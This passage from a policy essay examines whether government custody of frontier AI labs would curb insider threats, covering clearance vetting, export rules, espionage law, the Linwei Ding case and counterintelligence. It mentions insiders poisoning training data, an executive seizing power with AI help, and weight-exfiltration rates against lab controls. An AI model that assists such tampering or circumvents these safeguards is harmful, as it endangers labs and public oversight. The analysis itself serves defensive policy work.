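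Companies acting alone therefore cannot match a clearance investigation. The government can see more of a person's finances, compare his contacts with its own intelligence files, give him a polygraph test and exclude him if he is not a citizen. But the polygraph and citizenship laws make exceptions for government work, and the 1995 order defines "employee" broadly enough to include contractors' staff. Together, these provisions would let the government use all of these powers on a private laboratory's staff.

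### Eight months for each person

Czyz (2026) told Congress in *Personnel Vetting*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, that the fastest 90 percent of first Top Secret clearances took an average of 206 days in early 2025. The goal was 114 days. The slowest tenth, which this average leaves out, probably includes many people who have lived abroad or have foreign relatives, and such people are common in AI laboratories.

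Clearance times have since improved. The Performance Accountability Council reports an average of 148 days for the first three months of 2026, again counting only the fastest 90 percent of cases, in a category that includes Top Secret. It has also set a harder target of 75 days. The best guide for a laboratory is probably the figure for defence contractors' staff. According to ClearanceJobs (2026), a recruitment site for people with clearances, they waited an average of 243 days for an initial Top Secret clearance, counting every case. The investigation took 97 of those days. Adjudication, in which officials assess what the investigation found, took 126, more than half the wait. All such figures call for caution, because GAO found that more than 60 percent of the clearance data it reviewed was unreliable.

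Suppose a laboratory hires 1,000 people a year, at a steady rate, into jobs that require a Top Secret clearance. If each clearance takes 243 days, about 670 people will be waiting at any one time. A researcher who applied in February 2026, when Anthropic's staff began to use Mythos Preview, would have received clearance in October, after Anthropic had released the model's successor, Mythos 5.

The government's usual solution is to let people start early. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), about 80 percent of people undergoing vetting can start work on a preliminary decision, although only about half of agencies supplied data. That decision rests on fingerprints, a clean form and the record checks most likely to reveal a problem. A new employee can spend the remaining months on non-sensitive work,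 if the laboratory has enough of it. If the laboratory gives him access to the weights, he may have time to copy them long before the full investigation ends.

Neither the cost nor the number of investigations would be much of an obstacle. A Top Secret investigation costs several thousand dollars, so investigating 3,000 people would cost something like $20 million, very little for a company that spends billions on computing. The previous quarter's edition of the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) reports about 142,000 initial investigations in a year at the level that includes Top Secret, so another 3,000 would add about 2 percent. If the government considered the laboratories urgent, it could also investigate their staff first, though other applicants would then wait longer.

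The government's own record with vetting technology is less encouraging. The Defense Department began building a new computer system for background investigations in 2016 and expected to finish it in 2019. It now hopes to finish in fiscal year 2027. It had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and its predecessors by 2024, and plans to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. Czyz still considers the schedule unreliable. The department started the project because the government discovered in 2015 that intruders, whom American officials linked to China, had reached the vetting files of more than 22 million people. These files contain the debts, foreign relatives and private troubles that a foreign intelligence service would want to know about before approaching someone. Vetting every researcher at the frontier laboratories would create a similar file on each of them, which the government would have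 to guard better.

### Three insiders among three thousand

A more basic difficulty is that rogue insiders are presumably rare, and tests for rare conditions usually produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 3 of a laboratory's 3,000 employees are rogue, and that a screening test flags 80 percent of rogue employees and 16 percent of the others. On average, the test will flag 2.4 rogue employees and about 480 innocent ones.

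An employee picked at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being rogue. If the test flags him, that chance rises to about 1 in 200, so he is still almost certainly innocent. The chance rises because the test flags 80 percent of rogue insiders but only 16 percent of innocent employees. If the three insiders' results are independent, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one passes.

These rates come from a well-known calculation. In 2003 the National Research Council, part of the American national academies, published a study of the polygraph in which it imagined testing 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. With the test set to catch most of the spies, it would flag 8 of them along with 1,598 innocent people. With the test set to spare the innocent, it would flag only 39 of them but would miss 8 of the 10 spies. The Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to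 justify relying on it to screen federal employees. Scaled down to the imaginary laboratory, its two settings give these results:

| | Set to catch most insiders | Set to spare the innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders flagged, out of 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Innocent employees flagged, out of 2,997 | about 480 | about 12 |
| Chance that a flagged person is an insider | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 20 |

A clearance can involve more than one test, and an adjudicator who sees a worrying result can ask for more investigation. A second test with the same error rates, applied only to the people flagged by the first, would still flag about 77 innocent employees and, on average, 1.9 insiders. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but a nervous person may well fail both, and a trained agent may pass both. Investigators would also have to examine hundreds of innocent employees closely, and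 some might resent it enough to leave. A laboratory that instead dismissed everyone flagged by the first test would lose a sixth of its staff and could still be employing one of the three insiders.

The calculation understates the value of vetting because it leaves out deterrence. Some people with something to hide will never apply for a job that requires a clearance, and nobody can count them. The result also depends heavily on the number of rogue insiders, which is unknown. If *America's Superintelligence Project* is right that foreign agents have already penetrated the laboratories, there might be 30 rogue employees among the 3,000. The same test would then flag 24 of them, and a flagged employee would have roughly a 1 in 21 chance of being rogue. Heavy screening is therefore easier to justify the more rogue employees one believes there are.

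### Foreign staff

In the United States, only citizens can hold a security clearance. ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* describes a rare exception, the Limited Access Authorization, for a foreigner with an unusual skill that the government urgently needs. In general, the government must show that nobody with a clearance is available for the work. The 1995 order limits this access to specific programmes or contracts. A leading AI researcher might well qualify, but the procedure was never meant for much of a company's research staff.

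The laboratories do not publish their researchers' citizenship, so estimates of the foreign share rely on rough substitutes, such as where researchers took their first degree. The think tank MacroPolo found that, of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. These figures include researchers at universities, and some of the Chinese graduates have presumably become American citizens. Even so, a laboratory that employed only people eligible for clearances would probably lose many of its best researchers, and some of them might go to work for a foreign competitor.

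The temporary restriction on Anthropic's models in June 2026 was close to a citizenship rule. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company on 12 June that it needed a licence before giving Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any "foreign person". Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for every customer.

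Nothing suggests that officials suspected anyone at Anthropic. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The company's foreign staff lost access because export law classed them with foreign customers.

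Anthropic's foreign employees regained access to the models in two stages. A second letter from Lutnick on 26 June lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for them and for a list of trusted organisations (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The letter did not extend the exemption to Fable 5 (Mondaq, 2026, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*). For four days, Anthropic could legally give a foreign engineer Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, but not Fable 5, the public version with extra safeguards. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

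The restriction would have been a poor way to deal with insiders even if that had been its purpose. It applied equally to a foreign engineer whom Anthropic had trusted for years and to one who had arrived the week before, and it did not affect Americans. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) argues for published rules for vetting foreign employees in sensitive jobs according to the risk each one poses. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the letter already allows agencies to help AI companies with vetting. According to the same article, however, officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models and dropped the idea after the industry objected.

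A recent arrest has added to the pressure for such a ban. Mint reports that in October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. He is a Saudi citizen and a permanent resident of the United States, and the reported charges do not mention a foreign government. The rule for clearances would have excluded him, but a ban based on export law's usual definition of a foreign person would not, because that definition leaves out permanent residents. If the allegation is true, the case shows that an employee with lawful access to the building can turn against the company, but one case cannot show that foreign employees are more likely to do so than American ones.

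### How two spies passed the Manhattan Project's vetting

The Manhattan Project is the obvious historical test, since it had military security and its leaders knew other countries would want its secrets. Even so, at least two physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, passed those secrets to the Soviet Union independently of each other.

Klaus Fuchs had joined the German Communist Party before fleeing to Britain in 1933. The German consulate in Bristol told the local police that he was a communist, but the British security service gave little weight to a report from the Nazis. Britain interned him as an enemy alien in 1940 and then released him. Its atomic bomb project needed good physicists, so it took him on in 1941, and he soon offered his services to Soviet intelligence. When he went to America with a British team in late 1943, the Americans accepted Britain's assurance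 that it had vetted him. He moved to Los Alamos in 1944 and gave the Soviet Union a detailed account of the plutonium bomb. American codebreakers helped expose him only in 1949, and he confessed early the next year.

Theodore Hall, by contrast, was an American who arrived at Los Alamos from Harvard in early 1944, aged eighteen. In October, while on leave in New York, he offered what he knew to the Soviet Union because he feared what might happen if the United States alone had the bomb. The FBI questioned him in 1951 but never charged him.

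A modern clearance investigation would probably have stopped Fuchs. He was not an American citizen, and the consulate had reported his politics. The vetting failed because officials discounted the evidence they had, needed his skills and relied on an ally's word. Hall's case is more troubling because better vetting might not have helped. He had left-wing friends, as many students did then, but he was too young to have much of a past to investigate, such as debts or a criminal record. Neither man spied for money, so searching their bank records would have helped little.

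The security officers sometimes suspected the wrong person. They objected to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, because he had many communist friends and relatives. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, overruled them in 1943 because he considered Oppenheimer essential. Most historians think Oppenheimer never spied for anyone. Groves's decision was probably right, but it shows how easily the leaders of an urgent project can set aside vetting for someone they cannot replace. The leaders of an AI laboratory in a race would be tempted to do the same for their best researchers, whether the laboratory was public or private.

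The cases of Fuchs and Hall are enough to reject the idea that government vetting would make a frontier laboratory safe from its own scientists. They don't give a success rate for vetting, though. Fuchs and Hall are famous because they got through, while the applicants whom security officers turned away, some of whom might have become spies, are mostly forgotten.

### Ambition

The clearance process is best at finding signs that a person is vulnerable to pressure or breaks rules, such as relatives abroad, debts and lies, and is worse at assessing beliefs. The guidelines state that there is "no positive test for allegiance", so adjudicators have to look for signs of disloyalty, which a disloyal person may not have shown.

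Vetting is even weaker against a rogue executive. None of the 13 guidelines for granting a clearance is about wanting power. The first covers support for overthrowing the government by unlawful means, and an adjudicator who learned that a chief executive was planning a coup would refuse him a clearance. But the executive is unlikely to disclose such a plan, and he may not have formed it yet. He may also have no debts, no foreign relatives and an honest record. Evidence that he had repeatedly deceived his colleagues might count against him under the guideline on personal conduct, if they were willing to tell an investigator. Ambition alone would not, and screening for it would not distinguish him from most other chief executives.

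Moving the final decision to the government would not mean that better-vetted people made it. The guidelines do not apply to the president, the vice president or members of Congress, who hold office by election, and a president can give other people access at his discretion.

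## Criminal penalties for insiders

The second of the four claims, about criminal punishment, supports state custody only when stated narrowly, because criminal law already covers private companies' staff. American law allows much harsher punishment for betraying state secrets than for betraying company secrets, and a private laboratory's secrets ordinarily fall under the milder laws.

### Company secrets and state secrets

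The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 is the main federal law against stealing company secrets. It protects trade secrets, meaning information valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Model weights on a guarded server should qualify easily. A person commits theft of trade secrets by knowingly taking or copying one for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, while intending or knowing that this will harm the owner.

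The same Act punishes economic espionage more severely. Under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* (2021), prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that his act would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent, but they do not have to show an economic motive. An ordinary-looking company counts as an instrumentality if a foreign government substantially owns or controls it, according to the Justice Department's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four*, an archived guide for prosecutors.

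The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who enter computers without permission or damage them, but it is weak against insiders who only look at or copy data. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had not broken the Act when he searched a licence-plate database for money. His job allowed him to use the database, and his reasons did not matter. An engineer whose job lets him access a model's weights would probably have the same defence if he copied them, though it would not help him against a charge of trade-secret theft.

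The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to obtain national defence information with intent or reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation (U.S. Code, *Espionage and Censorship*). The maximum sentence is ten years (LSU Law, *Espionage Act*). Passing the information to a foreign government or one of its citizens can bring life imprisonment or death (PocketLaw, *Gathering or delivering defense information to aid foreign government*). A death sentence requires a further finding by the jury or judge, for example that the information directly concerned nuclear weapons.

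The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects a category of nuclear information called Restricted Data. The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for passing it on with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and its *Receipt of Restricted Data* sets the same maximum for acquiring it with that intent. The maximum for passing it on is ten years if the person only had reason to believe that the data would have either effect, according to FindLaw's *Communication of Restricted Data*.

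| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Longest sentence per count |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets | Knowing theft, for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, with intent or knowledge that it will harm the owner | 10 years |
| Economic espionage | Knowing theft, with intent or knowledge that it will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent | 15 years |
| Computer fraud, by access | Obtaining information from a computer, or part of one, that was off limits | 1 year, or 5 in serious cases, such as theft for profit |
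| Computer fraud, by damage | Intentional damage without permission | 10 years |
| Espionage Act, gathering | Obtaining defence information with intent or reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation | 10 years |
| Espionage Act, delivery | Passing defence information to a foreign government or its people, with the same intent or reason to believe | Death or life |
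| Atomic Energy Act, with intent | Passing on or acquiring Restricted Data in order to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life |
| Atomic Energy Act, with reason to believe | Passing on Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will have that effect | 10 years |

The difference in what prosecutors must prove may matter as much as the difference in sentences. They can more easily show that a trained engineer had reason to believe his files would help China than that he intended to help the Chinese government. Under another law, federal employees and contractors face up to five years in prison for removing classified documents without authority and keeping them somewhere unauthorised, and prosecutors do not have to show whom the person meant to help.

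### What the government can classify

President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. They must also expect its disclosure to damage national security, and it must concern a listed subject, such as weapons systems or intelligence methods. The weights of a frontier model might well meet the last two conditions, but officials cannot ordinarily classify them because a private laboratory makes them with its own money for its own customers. Officials can still classify their own report on what the model can do.

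The main sections of the Espionage Act cover information "relating to the national defense", whether or not it is classified, and courts decide what that phrase means. However, courts have generally required that the government itself kept the information secret, and classification is the usual evidence of this. A prosecutor who applied the Act to a wholly private model would have to argue that a company's product was a defence secret even though no official had ever treated it as one.

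State custody would remove this difficulty. If officials decided who could have access to a model, they would have a good claim to control it and could classify the weights. A researcher who copied them for a foreign intelligence service could then face life in prison instead of 15 years. This is the best argument for custody based on penalties, but it supports control and not necessarily ownership, since the order accepts either. Classification would also require everyone who handled the weights to have a clearance, which would exclude most of a laboratory's foreign researchers.

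### Secrecy without custody

The government can already impose secrecy on some private information. The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. The definition applies regardless of who produced or owns the data. A physicist who worked out a new bomb design at home would have created Restricted Data, which is why people describe such information as "born secret". Congress adopted the rule in 1946 together with a government monopoly on nuclear material. The rule has outlasted the monopoly, so Congress could presumably protect frontier models in a similar way without taking over the laboratories.

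The rule has had one famous test in court. In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had pieced the design together from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government said the article contained Restricted Data and asked a federal court to block publication. Judge Robert Warren granted the request in March. He accepted that the article was not a set of instructions, but thought it might help another country build the bomb sooner and that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war. The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a Madison newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and Morland's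 article appeared in the November issue.

The government won in the only court that ruled, but the secret came out anyway. No higher court has decided whether the First Amendment allows the government to silence someone who never had access to its secrets. An insider at an AI laboratory would have a much weaker defence than Morland, because he would have promised confidentiality and taken the information from his employer. A born-secret rule for AI would therefore be easiest to defend for model weights, which nobody can reconstruct from published sources, and hardest to defend for training methods, which a university researcher might discover independently but be legally barred from publishing.

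Secrecy orders on patent applications are a weaker tool. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an inventor to keep an invention secret, even one made privately, when disclosure would harm national security. Breaking the order carries at most two years in prison. The order also applies only to inventions in patent applications, and a laboratory that wants to keep a training method secret has little reason to file one, since patenting the method would normally require publishing it.

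Contracts are the most useful exception. Information that a company produces for the government can be classified even if the company's own employees produce it on company premises. The Espionage Act expressly covers places where companies do research on military equipment under contract with the United States. An OpenAI engineer who stole a model that the company had trained for the Department of War under a classified contract could face the same penalties as a spy inside the Pentagon. Such a contract would not automatically cover the company's commercial models, but the government could offer to pay for a version of each frontier model if the company accepted classification of the shared weights. The company might refuse if classification prevented it from selling the model to anyone else.

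### Linwei Ding and Google's secrets

Linwei Ding's case is the best test so far of whether existing law applies to AI theft. Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the data centres where it trains AI models. In May 2022 he began copying text from internal documents into the notes app on his company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to his personal cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, over roughly a year. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* refers to more than 2,000 pages of confidential information containing trade secrets.

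The trade secrets concerned Google's custom AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a special network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The files could have helped a competitor build a machine for training frontier models, but they did not include the weights of a finished model.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document on Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". While he was in China seeking investors, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it look as if he was at work. In late 2023 he applied to a government programme in Shanghai that recruits skilled people from abroad, and wrote that he wanted to help China catch up in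 computing power. That December he downloaded the files to his own computer, and less than two weeks later he resigned.

Prosecutors first charged Ding, a former Google engineer, with four counts of trade-secret theft (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). In February 2025 they raised this to seven counts and added seven counts of economic espionage. Ding argued that economic espionage required a foreign government to have sponsored the theft, but Judge Vince Chhabria found no such requirement in the law (order quoted in Courthouse News). Ding's lawyer said at the trial that his client had never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*). The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026. The Justice Department called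 it the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI.

Judge Chhabria overturned half of Ding's conviction less than seven months after it was reached. He acquitted Ding of economic espionage on 20 August, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports. Prosecutors had charged Ding with thefts that ended in April 2023, but their evidence of his interest in Chinese state bodies came from the following autumn. Chhabria wrote that this evidence "merely suggested" that Ding had by then "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". In June, however, he had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant the thefts to benefit himself and his company, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

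On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison, less one day, and two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, partly to deter others in Silicon Valley, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, while the defence wanted three months at home. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria considered too low. He also ordered Ding to pay almost $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him in October.

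The Ding case shows that existing law covers the theft of AI secrets from a private company, but also that a high maximum sentence may mean little in practice. Ding faced up to 70 years on the seven remaining counts and received one year. Federal sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on the financial loss, which is hard to measure when the thief has not sold or used what he took. Congress or the U.S. Sentencing Commission could change that without giving the government custody of frontier AI.

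Prosecutors would have had an easier case against Ding if Google had produced the designs under a classified contract. They could have charged him with removing classified documents, without having to show when he first thought of helping the Chinese state. But the longest sentences under the Espionage Act would have required proof that he had passed the designs to a foreigner or tried to.

Economic espionage can bring a severe sentence where the foreign connection is clear. *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, by the law firm Sidley, cites the 15-year sentence given in 2014 to Walter Liew, who had sold DuPont's method for making a white pigment to Chinese state-owned companies. Foreign companies are harder to punish. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its long-running case against the Pangang Group, one of the companies involved. Sidley remarks that a criminal court is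 often the hardest place to get a result.

### Insiders who steal nothing

The laws on secrets fit an insider who copies something and gives it to someone else, but they fit badly when the insider tampers with a model or uses it for himself.

An engineer who adds doctored examples to a training dataset out of a grudge takes nothing, but the Economic Espionage Act also covers people who alter or destroy a trade secret without authority. A charge of trade-secret theft would still require her to have intended an economic benefit for somebody else. If she did it for a foreign government, economic espionage might fit. Otherwise the computer damage offence is more promising. She could argue that her job allowed her to edit the dataset, but a similar argument failed in 2017, when a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Michael Thomas, an IT administrator who had deleted his employer's backup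 files shortly before he resigned. His job included deleting files, but the court held that it did not give him permission to cause this damage. Prosecutors would probably have more trouble proving that the engineer intended the damage, because a few hundred bad examples can look like carelessness.

The chief executive with a private, unlogged model is much harder to charge. He decides who may use the model, so he has permission to use it, and he has not taken it out of the company. Prosecutors might charge him with fraud if he lied to the board to obtain computing time worth millions of dollars. They could not charge him with fraud merely for betraying the company's trust, because in 2010 the Supreme Court limited such charges to bribes and kickbacks. Shareholders could sue him, but a lawsuit would not put him in prison. If he planned to overthrow the government, the obvious charge would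 be seditious conspiracy, which carries up to 20 years in prison but requires a plan to use force and at least two people. An executive who conspired only with AI systems, as in the future Aschenbrenner fears, would probably not meet the two-person requirement.

Custody would narrow this gap somewhat. If the government owned the model, a manager who used it for himself might be guilty of converting government property, which carries up to ten years in prison. If the model counted as defence material, an engineer who made it defective to harm the national defence could also face ten years. The Atomic Energy Act allows a life sentence for tampering with certain Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. None of these offences would reliably cover the person at the top, because an official with authority to decide what the model is for could describe almost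 any use of it as government business.

New legislation could deal with the problem more directly, and Congress has closed a similar gap before. Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at Goldman Sachs, copied the bank's secret trading code in 2009 and was sentenced to about eight years in prison. An appeals court overturned his conviction in 2012, partly because trade-secret law then covered only products in commerce or meant for it, and the bank did not intend to sell its code. Congress amended the law later that year. Without that amendment, the law might not have covered a laboratory's internal models.

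A law on tampering could make it a crime to plant a hidden behaviour in a frontier model, whatever the motive and whoever gave the order. Under US financial law, a chief executive who knowingly certifies a false financial report has since 2002 faced up to ten years in prison, or 20 if he does so wilfully. Congress could require the heads of AI laboratories, under similar penalties, to certify that they have logged every use of their strongest models. The chief executive in the example would then have to give up his private model, admit to it or commit a serious crime by lying. Such a law would apply equally to the head of a private company and the head of a national project, provided that someone independent enforced it.

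### Who would be deterred

Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Raising the maximum sentence for stealing weights from 10 years to life might therefore deter fewer thefts than better logging, which makes a theft easier to prove. But prosecutors cannot always use the evidence they have. The FBI had strong evidence against the atomic spy Theodore Hall, but he was never prosecuted because the evidence came from decoded Soviet messages that American officials did not want to reveal in court. If an insider stole from a classified AI project, prosecutors might face the same choice between convicting the insider and keeping a secret.

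Penalties should still deter many employees, since a well-paid engineer would lose a great deal by spending even one year in prison. But an employee who believes he is preventing a catastrophe may accept prison, as some leakers have.

Longer prison sentences do little to deter an executive who hopes to seize power and expects to succeed. He will go to prison only if he fails, because success would give him authority over the people who might have prosecuted him. A longer sentence may even make him more dangerous once he has started, since he gains little by stopping if the evidence against him already exists. Controls that make success unlikely matter far more for such a person than the punishment does.

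An insider with the president's support may not need to seize power to escape punishment. The president appoints the attorney general and can pardon federal crimes. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that a president is immune from prosecution for using certain core powers, including his dealings with the Justice Department. State prosecutors offer some protection, because a president cannot pardon state crimes and California has its own laws against stealing trade secrets. But federal officials are often immune from state prosecution for acts within their duties, so moving a laboratory into the federal government could weaken that protection.

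### The Super Intelligence Task Force

The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November 2026. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not just systems that far exceed humans. Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss lead the task force and report to Attorney General Todd Blanche, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force also includes members from the FBI and the department's National Security Division.

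A memorandum of 13 October, described in the National Law Review, directs the task force to coordinate the department's criminal and civil cases on AI, keep investigations from interfering with each other and recommend priorities. The task force will also deal with other agencies, take over the work of an earlier AI task force, write guidance for prosecutors and advise on new laws. The memorandum mentions foreign states, criminal organisations and "individual or corporate actors" who break the law, so in principle it covers employees, foreign agents and executives.

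However, the task force cannot create new offences, and its instructions may discourage it from proposing some useful ones. The memorandum asks for legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the January memo that created the earlier task force, similarly objected to a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" in the states. A law that made executives certify their logs would also have to require them to keep logs, which the administration might well consider burdensome.

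Prosecutors should also notify the task force, when it asks, of new AI investigations and of plans to bring charges or settle a case. This could include cases like that of the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder. The National Law Review notes that the memorandum does not appear to require the task force's approval, but expects the process to slow investigations and give defence lawyers another place to make their case. An ordinary engineer would probably gain little from this, but a chief executive with friends in Washington could have his lawyers approach two senior political appointees before prosecutors charged him.

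## Counterintelligence and the protection of model weights

Vetting takes place mostly before people get access, and punishment comes after they have misused it. Counterintelligence covers the time in between, when a foreign agent is already at work undetected. The argument for state custody is stronger here than it is for vetting or punishment, because several of the methods that catch spies would be illegal for a company or far beyond its means.

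### How the state finds a foreign agent

The hypothetical researcher with parents abroad does nothing unusual at work for two years, so his employer's logs contain nothing suspicious. The first clue will probably come from the intelligence service that recruited him.

The best source on a foreign intelligence service's thefts is someone inside that service. In 1981 and 1982 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents on the Soviet effort to steal Western technology, including the names of some 250 officers involved. Western governments could then watch or expel those officers, which was much easier than looking for leaks in thousands of factories. Intercepted messages can also identify spies, as they did with Klaus Fuchs. No laboratory could recruit a source like Vetrov or break a foreign service's codes.

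Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the FBI can ask a special court for permission to tap a suspect's phone, read his messages and secretly search his home. The court can grant it if there is probable cause to believe that he is an agent of a foreign power. If he is a citizen or permanent resident, the FBI must generally also show that his activities may involve a crime. A company can't legally bug an employee's home, but it can read its own logs without a warrant, and what it finds may help the FBI get one.

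Investigators can also use a double agent, who pretends to work for the foreign service while reporting to its opponents. In 2017 Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, helped arrange for an engineer at GE Aviation to lecture in Nanjing, and later asked him for details of the company's jet engines. The FBI alerted GE and persuaded the engineer to keep corresponding with Xu. When Xu asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop, GE helped prepare one that gave nothing important away. When Xu travelled to Belgium in April 2018 to meet the engineer, local police arrested him. In 2022 an American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

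The government can sometimes arrest an agent before he steals anything, because it is a crime to act in the United States for a foreign government without notifying the attorney general. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges Two Individuals With Acting As Agents Of The PRC* announced such charges against two Chinese nationals, one of them a permanent resident, and claimed that the arrests had disrupted a secret network of the Ministry of State Security. A company can only dismiss a suspect, which protects its files but also warns the people who sent him. The government and a laboratory may therefore disagree about how to handle a spy, since counterintelligence officers often prefer to leave him in place and see whom he meets, while a laboratory with its weights at risk will want him removed.

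### What a company can do

A company knows much better than the FBI what its employees normally do at work. It can see from its logs that an engineer has started opening files unrelated to his job, and it can divide its projects into compartments so that each team sees only what it needs. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* describes OpenAI's version of this, which was in place by mid-2025 and called "information tenting". OpenAI reduced the number of people who knew about new algorithms and products, limited where they could discuss them, and put fingerprint scanners around its offices. Its computers could not connect to the outside world without approval.

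Model weights are hard to steal partly because they are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. An agent who could smuggle out one gigabyte a day without setting off an alarm would need about five and a half years to copy it, or well over a year after compressing it to a quarter of its size. Anthropic made use of this when it tightened its security in May 2025 for the release of Claude Opus 4. It limited the rate at which data could leave the systems that hold the weights, and also required a second person to approve access to the weights. Rate limits don't protect training methods, which can be short enough to fit on two pages.

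AI companies train staff to recognize approaches by spies. In one scenario OpenAI has presented to employees, a spy who has brought a child to a San Francisco playground makes small talk with an employee and asks about work. Mint reports that the company also warns staff about seduction and tells them to wipe their whiteboards in case a foreign intelligence service has recruited the cleaners. Anthropic and Google have given their employees similar warnings. In the same article, Aviv Nahum, who sells software for detecting insider risks, says that companies traditionally verify a person's identity and then trust their behavior, which misses people who become disloyal later. Nahum has a commercial interest in this argument, but clearance investigations have the same weakness.

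### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), somebody had put it there about two days earlier. The room had no camera, but The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Abdulrahman Alfozan near the room almost a dozen times that month. Alfozan, an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025, had no authority to attend meetings there. A bag left in another room contained his wallet and a second, similar recorder.

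OpenAI says it used its own models to analyse the device, identified Alfozan and referred the case to the FBI. Agents arrested him on 9 October, and the Justice Department announced the arrest on 13 October. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had taken model weights, source code or customer data.

Much of the early evidence came from records of what Alfozan had typed. Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, he had asked a workplace tool about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives sat. A chatbot account associated with his wife contained questions about how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its memory card. A later court filing alleged that he had also used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

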